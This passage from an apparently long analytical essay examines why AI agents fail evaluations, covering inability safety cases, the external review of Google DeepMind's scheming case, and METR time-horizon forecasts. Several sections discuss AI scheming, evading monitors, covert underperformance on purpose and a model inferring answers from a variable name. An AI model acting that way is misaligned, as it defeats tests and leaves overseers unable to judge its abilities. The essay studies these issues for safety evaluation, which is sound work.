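| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
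| Coronavirus entry into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The scores barely differ, so refusals probably didn't keep Astra below the warning levels. This is the same logic as fixing a suspected cause and rerunning the agent. The levels are less certain, since OpenAI calls them preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 experts.

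Anthropic used the same approach when it tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed, and the fully trained version refused.

Testing a version of a model that doesn't refuse won't explain every low score. On an older OpenAI test, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Each problem had exactly one right answer, so random guessing would score about 20%. A score of zero is therefore poor evidence that Astra knows nothing about proteins, and someone would need to check what it did instead. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because transcripts showed that some earlier versions of the model had worked out from a variable's name that only one candidate was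 right.

Developers also acknowledge that outsiders may get more from a model than they did. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or another scaffold could improve them. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI combines what the model achieved over five attempts, which suits a threat from people who can retry. Astra got full marks, and OpenAI concluded from this and other tests that the model had reached its highest risk level for hacking. OpenAI therefore now has to rely on safeguards against hacking and can't argue that the model is incapable of it.

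Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds an inability argument into company policy. The framework defines levels of dangerous capability, and if a model reaches none of them, the company treats its risk as acceptable "because it should not possess the capabilities required". The framework warns that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company did when testing it. The company's evaluators therefore try to use "appropriate" scaffolds and computing power, but the framework doesn't define how much is enough.

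Google DeepMind defines one level in a way that puts the burden of proof on the company. A model reaches this level if its stealth and situational awareness are good enough that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. Under this wording, a failure that nobody can explain shouldn't count as evidence of safety.

### Google DeepMind's case about scheming

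In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. The first premise is that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and basic situational awareness (the ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment) to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on tests of these abilities.

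*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., April 2026) describes an outside assessment by six reviewers. They spent about four person-months on it and listed about twenty "defeaters", objections that would defeat a step in the argument if unanswered. Google DeepMind had already raised about half of them.

Several defeaters concern why the model failed. The company had acknowledged that the tests might be too hard or too specific, and that poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance might explain the results. The reviewers add that nine of the 11 situational awareness tests are variations on one problem, in which the model must realise it can't finish a task without editing a configuration file. A model could understand its situation and still fail all nine because it gives up too easily or uses its tools badly. The 11 tests therefore amount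 to about three independent pieces of evidence.

The five stealth tests are also uneven. One requires the model to break rules strategically over a long task, and the model could fail it through poor planning as easily as through a lack of stealth. Poor planning would also limit the model's ability to scheme, but developers are working hard to improve models' planning. If poor planning is what holds the model back, the argument could stop holding with the next release, while the people making it believe that it rests on a lack of stealth.

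The reviewers found two of the stealth tests informative, one on covering up evidence and one on evading a monitor. They judge that the results moderately support the claim that the model lacks these abilities on the tests themselves, and weakly support the claim that it lacks them in real use. That seems fair, because the tests mostly examined the model by itself, whereas a deployed agent may have a memory, more tools and instructions with a lot of detail about its situation.

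One of their standards is probably too strict for this kind of evidence. They write that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which black-box testing alone can't demonstrate. By the zero-successes formula, demonstrating that rate would take about three billion failed runs. But the probability of harm also depends on whether the model is misaligned, whether it tries anything and whether other defences stop it, so a single test doesn't have to show a probability that low. Nobody has good estimates for those other factors either, though.

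The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it as research. They assessed it as if it supported a release, which is a much higher standard. They also praised it for being unusually open about its structure and weaknesses.

### Could a customer rely on it?

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagined a robotics company that wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work alongside people. The safety case turned out to be of limited use to this company.

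One reason is the scale of harm, since the review had interpreted "severe harm" as more than $1 billion in losses or more than a hundred deaths, while the imaginary company wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. The unanswered defeaters were another obstacle. The case also covers use inside Google, where the company could assume a certain quality of human oversight. Customers who buy the model don't get that oversight with it.

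Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that the case was arguably never an inability argument. Its conclusion is that the model can't cause severe harm under Google's oversight, which makes it closer to a control argument, one that relies on outside measures to contain a model whatever it tries to do. This matters for the diagnosis because if a model failed when a monitor caught it, the failure is evidence about the monitor as well as the model, and might not recur where monitoring is weaker.

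The team designed controls for the imaginary company instead, including checks on the agent's code and robots that stay safe if bad code gets through. Many of the defeaters that would be fatal to an inability argument became less serious, but some remained, such as the possibility that the agent acts faster than its overseers can respond. The team then changed the decision from deploying the agent to investing in more controls and evidence. This was a role-playing exercise, so it doesn't show that the controls would work.

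They also expect inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable models. OpenAI's finding about Astra and hacking fits this prediction, though its biological results suggest the arguments may remain viable longer in some fields than in others.

### Underperforming on purpose

A model that fails deliberately can imitate either kind of failure. Consistently wrong answers on one subject look like a lack of ability, and occasional errors look like avoidable mistakes. Reading trajectories may not reveal that the failures are deliberate. After testing Astra, OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra underperformed covertly when researchers told it to, which isn't evidence that it does so unprompted. But a developer who can't rule out deliberate underperformance should treat low scores on dangerous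 tasks as a lower limit on the model's ability.

### When the slip is the hazard

In an inability argument, the developer hopes the agent will fail. The opposite is true when the agent is doing useful work and its mistakes could cause the harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. An AI agent with the same access could make the same kind of mistake.

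The reviewers use both incidents to challenge Google DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires great stealth. CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was well below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. In both cases, an ordinary change got past ordinary controls and caused the damage, so a test that finds no stealth provides little reassurance about this kind of harm.

The developer of such an agent has to show that it's reliable. The zero-successes formula still applies, with accidents in place of successes. Forty runs without an accident are consistent with an accident rate as high as 7.2%. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 accident-free runs, and an agent with a 0.1% accident rate would still have a 63% chance of at least one accident in 1,000 jobs. OpenAI similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish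 reliability across settings.

The evaluator also has to sort failures differently for a safety case. In a test of hacking ability, a dropped connection is a reason to discard the run. But if the agent will face dropped connections in real use, the evaluator should keep the run and check whether the agent left the system in a safe state. Refusals are usually harmless at the start of a job but may cause harm halfway through an update.

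Some developers may need to show both that a coding agent can't carry out a long cyberattack and that it rarely damages the software it works on. Raising the agent's accuracy from 97% to 99.9% per step would help with the second claim, but would also raise its chance of completing a 100-step attack from about 5% to 90%.

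## Using the diagnosis in a forecast

A forecaster who extends a trend in test results assumes, perhaps wrongly, that agents will keep failing for roughly the same reasons. If some tasks are broken, scores can level off while the agents keep improving. If many failures are avoidable mistakes, a better scaffold can raise scores above the trend without a new model. The most widely used trend of this kind is in METR's time horizon, the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate.

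### How METR computes a horizon

METR runs each agent six times on each task, then fits the same logistic curve as before, which predicts the chance of success P from the human time t. In log-odds, the curve is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here α is higher for more capable agents, and β, now in different units, is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the horizon is the t at which log₂ t = α/β. At 80% the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/β), which is about five if β is 0.6.

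METR does some diagnosis in producing each time-horizon figure. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a development set. After about 1,000 runs on the main tasks, they check whether the model had enough tokens, and human reviewers look at runs flagged for possible cheating. Tasks sometimes need repairs partway through. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

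### The latest horizons

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. It estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks.

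METR published an update with longer tasks on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 110 days.

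The individual horizons are much less certain than this steady growth suggests. METR (2026) says that the error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." One reason is that there are few long tasks. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the other 26 would take.

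Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because of the agents' poor perception.

### One broken task in ten

Suppose an agent's true 50% horizon is 240 minutes and β is 0.6, so its 80% horizon is 48 minutes. Suppose also that one task in ten, at every length, is impossible to pass. The observed success rate is then 0.9 times the true one. An observed rate of 50% therefore requires a true rate of 55.6%, which the agent reaches on tasks of about 185 minutes. An observed rate of 80% requires a true rate of 88.9%, which it reaches only on tasks of about 22 minutes.

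| Success rate | True horizon | Horizon on the observed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 240 minutes | 185 minutes |
| 80% | 48 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 90% | 19 minutes | None |

The broken tasks shorten the agent's measured 50% horizon by about a quarter and its 80% horizon by more than half. At the 50% horizon, the agent fails half of all tasks, and broken tasks account for a fifth of those failures. At the 80% horizon, it fails only a fifth of tasks, and broken tasks account for half of those failures. The observed success curve never rises above 90%, however short the task. METR cites this sensitivity to broken tasks as one reason it doesn't publish a 99% horizon.

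An evaluator who mistook these failures for a lack of ability would underestimate the agent but could still get the growth rate right. If one task in ten is broken at every length, the observed 50% horizon is always 77% of the true one, so both double in the same amount of time.

Broken tasks distort the measured growth rate more as agents approach the end of the task suite. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, ten of them broken. When an agent passes 45 of the 90 sound tasks, the broken ones account for 18% of its failures. When it passes 81, they account for 53%. Once an agent passes all 90, its only failures are on broken tasks, and later agents can't score above 90% however much they improve.

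The same thing can happen to the estimated horizon. In the next table, the tasks run from one minute to 17 hours, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and again one in ten is broken. The estimates come from fitting a logistic curve with the slope fixed at 0.6. (METR has tried a version in which every agent has the same slope.)

| True 50% horizon | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 38 minutes |
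| 4 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 16 hours | 5.9 hours |
| 64 hours | 12 hours |
| 256 hours | 17 hours |

The true horizon quadruples at each row, but the estimate grows more and more slowly and can never pass 21 hours. A forecaster would see progress levelling off when it wasn't. The 4-hour agent also gets a lower estimate than the 185 minutes above. The fitted curve has no ceiling at 90%, so failures on short broken tasks pull down the estimate at every length.

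METR's main method fits a separate slope for each agent, which can cause the opposite error. Failures on short broken tasks flatten the curve, and a nearly flat curve may not fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task. The estimate can then be much too high. In either case, the remedy is to find out why strong agents fail short tasks before fitting a curve.

### Errors in METR's own measurements

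METR has found faults like these in its own suite. In January 2026 it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. It generally removed or changed a task because the description was confusing, because agents could easily cheat, or because the scoring function had errors. These are the 50% horizons, in minutes, before and after the change of suite:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
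| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimates for the oldest models fell and those for the newest rose, so the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. Repairing broken tasks could raise the estimates for strong models, but METR also added many new tasks, which it thinks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The published figures don't separate the two effects.

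An error in the statistics can also mislead a forecaster. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake with regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. At 131 days per doubling, a 20% reduction is about six weeks of progress. That's small next to the error bars, but the mistake inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones, which made the trend look steeper than it was.

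Errors that affect all models equally do much less harm to a forecast of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed how METR times its human testers. It found that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, it would understate the length of those tasks in particular, and the doubling time could change.

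A few faulty tasks can also matter a lot when few tasks are near the frontier. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best agents' horizons lay between one and four hours for most of 2025, and that the suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Two broken tasks would have made up 14% of that group.

### Which failures disappear first

Some causes of failure take an afternoon to fix, while fixing a missing ability may mean waiting for a new model. Knowing what share of an agent's failures comes from each cause would therefore help a forecaster.

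METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed half its runs on the mixed tasks, those tasks account for a third of its failures in this range.

A scaffold that retried each task and always recognised a good attempt would turn the mixed tasks into successes and raise the success rate from 50% to about 67%. With β at 0.6, and if the benefit were the same on longer tasks, this would extend the horizon to about five hours. At 131 days per doubling, that gain equals roughly five months of progress. Real checkers make mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller. It would also come only once, because further retries can't help with tasks that the agent never passes.

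An ordinary change of scaffold has a much smaller effect. When METR moved its tests from its own software to AISI's, o3's horizon on the new task suite was 116 minutes with METR's software and 119 with AISI's. GPT-4o and o3 scored slightly better with METR's software on the original tasks. But both scaffolds were competent and neither was built to catch slips, so this comparison can't show what a scaffold designed to catch them would achieve.

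There's little sign that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has narrowed. We might expect it to narrow if slips were disappearing faster than missing abilities, because agents would become almost perfect on short tasks while still failing many long ones, which would make the curve steeper. METR reports very similar trends for the two horizons. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 agents and found that, on 11 of 12 measures, one slope shared by all of them predicted held-out results better than separate slopes did.

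I wouldn't put much weight on this, though. The gap between the two horizons also depends on how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and repeated runs in METR's data give the same result far too often for slips to explain most of the gap. So slips could be disappearing quickly without much effect on the ratio between the horizons.

The contrast between GPT-6.2 Astra's consistent errors and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's occasional ones in *Humanity's First Exam* fits the idea that avoidable mistakes disappear first as models improve. But it compares a small model with a large one rather than successive generations, and the slight gains in reliability that Rabanser and colleagues found are evidence against the idea.

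The failures that have lasted longest seem to involve judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's new tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result looks more like a missing ability than occasional mistakes, because a model that makes only occasional mistakes should have produced at least one useful evaluation if it had enough attempts.

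Epoch AI suggests that the difference arises because developers can most easily use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, where software can check the answer. AI progress in programming and mathematics has therefore sped up, but progress in work that is harder to check may not have.

This suggests that how easily work can be checked may predict future progress better than whether a failure was a slip or a missing ability. Retries require a way to recognise good attempts, and reinforcement learning requires a way to reward them. Models may therefore gain a missing programming ability within one generation, while careless errors could last for years in work that nobody can grade reliably. The evidence for this is still limited, because most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade.

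### Forecasting from a scale of ability

Forecasters can also extend a trend in ability itself. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one measure using a method based on item response theory, so forecasters who use it don't depend on a single suite of tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian note that the index is harder to interpret because it isn't tied to an outside unit such as human time.

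Measuring ability in human time can distort a forecast, because tasks that take people longer are not always much harder for agents. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks for agents and plotted it against how long people take. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier for an agent than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. An agent whose ability grew at a constant rate would seem to improve quickly in the flat region and then slow down.

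They warn that the relationship could flatten or steepen again on tasks longer than those in the suite, which run up to about 30 hours. A forecaster who extends the horizon trend to month-long tasks has no data on whether this happens. They also found that the agents' estimated abilities, once rescaled, almost exactly match METR's published horizons. The METR trend may therefore be a good record of how fast ability is growing, even where the lengths in hours are inaccurate.

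The ability scales suggest that progress has sped up. Using the ECI and three other measures, Epoch AI found a clear acceleration that coincided with the first reasoning models in 2024. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that the company had progressed about twice as fast on the index since October 2025 as before. This comparison assumes that a point on the index means the same amount of progress at every level, which is hard to check.

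Broken tasks probably don't explain this acceleration. They lower the strongest models' scores most, so an index that isn't corrected for them would tend to show a slowdown. Graders that accept wrong answers and models that memorized answers in training could have the opposite effect.

A larger problem arises when forecasters convert the index into hours of real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons derived from the index with figures OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. The derived horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that such forecasts badly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

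That's a fair criticism of anyone who reads METR's hours as hours of office work, which METR itself warns against. Its tasks are self-contained and graded by software, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Since horizons can differ by a factor of 40 to 100 between domains, a 33-fold gap doesn't show that the underlying trend is wrong. Some of the gap may also come from using an 80% horizon, though in the example above broken tasks changed that horizon by only a factor of about two, in the direction that would make the gap smaller.

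A high place on the index doesn't guarantee good work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the index with roughly equal scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 on these tasks.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

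Forecasts of time horizons have been both too high and too low. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5 had just been released with a horizon of a little over two hours, and even METR's later, higher estimate for it is under four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months after GPT-5's release.

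The next forecast missed in the other direction and was too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one work week is about 40 hours, so the result was near the top of the predicted range with a month of the year left.

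Simply extending the trend would have worked fairly well, given the right doubling time. These are the forecasts for one year after Claude Opus 4.5, starting from its horizon of 320 minutes:

| Trend used | Doubling time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 91 hours |

The middle forecast is very close to 40 hours. This is only one test, and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the agreement may be partly luck. The choice of trend changed the forecast almost fivefold, while one broken task in ten shortened the 50% horizon by a quarter, so diagnosing the failures wouldn't have settled the main uncertainty in this forecast. Diagnosis matters more for forecasts of reliable performance, where the same broken tasks cut the horizon by more than half, and for deciding whether an apparent plateau is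 real.

Metavert projects month-long tasks by mid-2027 if the doubling continues. If the measured doubling slows before then, METR's staff could check the tasks and the trajectories before concluding that progress has slowed. Six runs on each of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite would total 186. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per run. At that rate, reading all 186 would take 62 to 74 hours, or perhaps several times that because these runs are so long.
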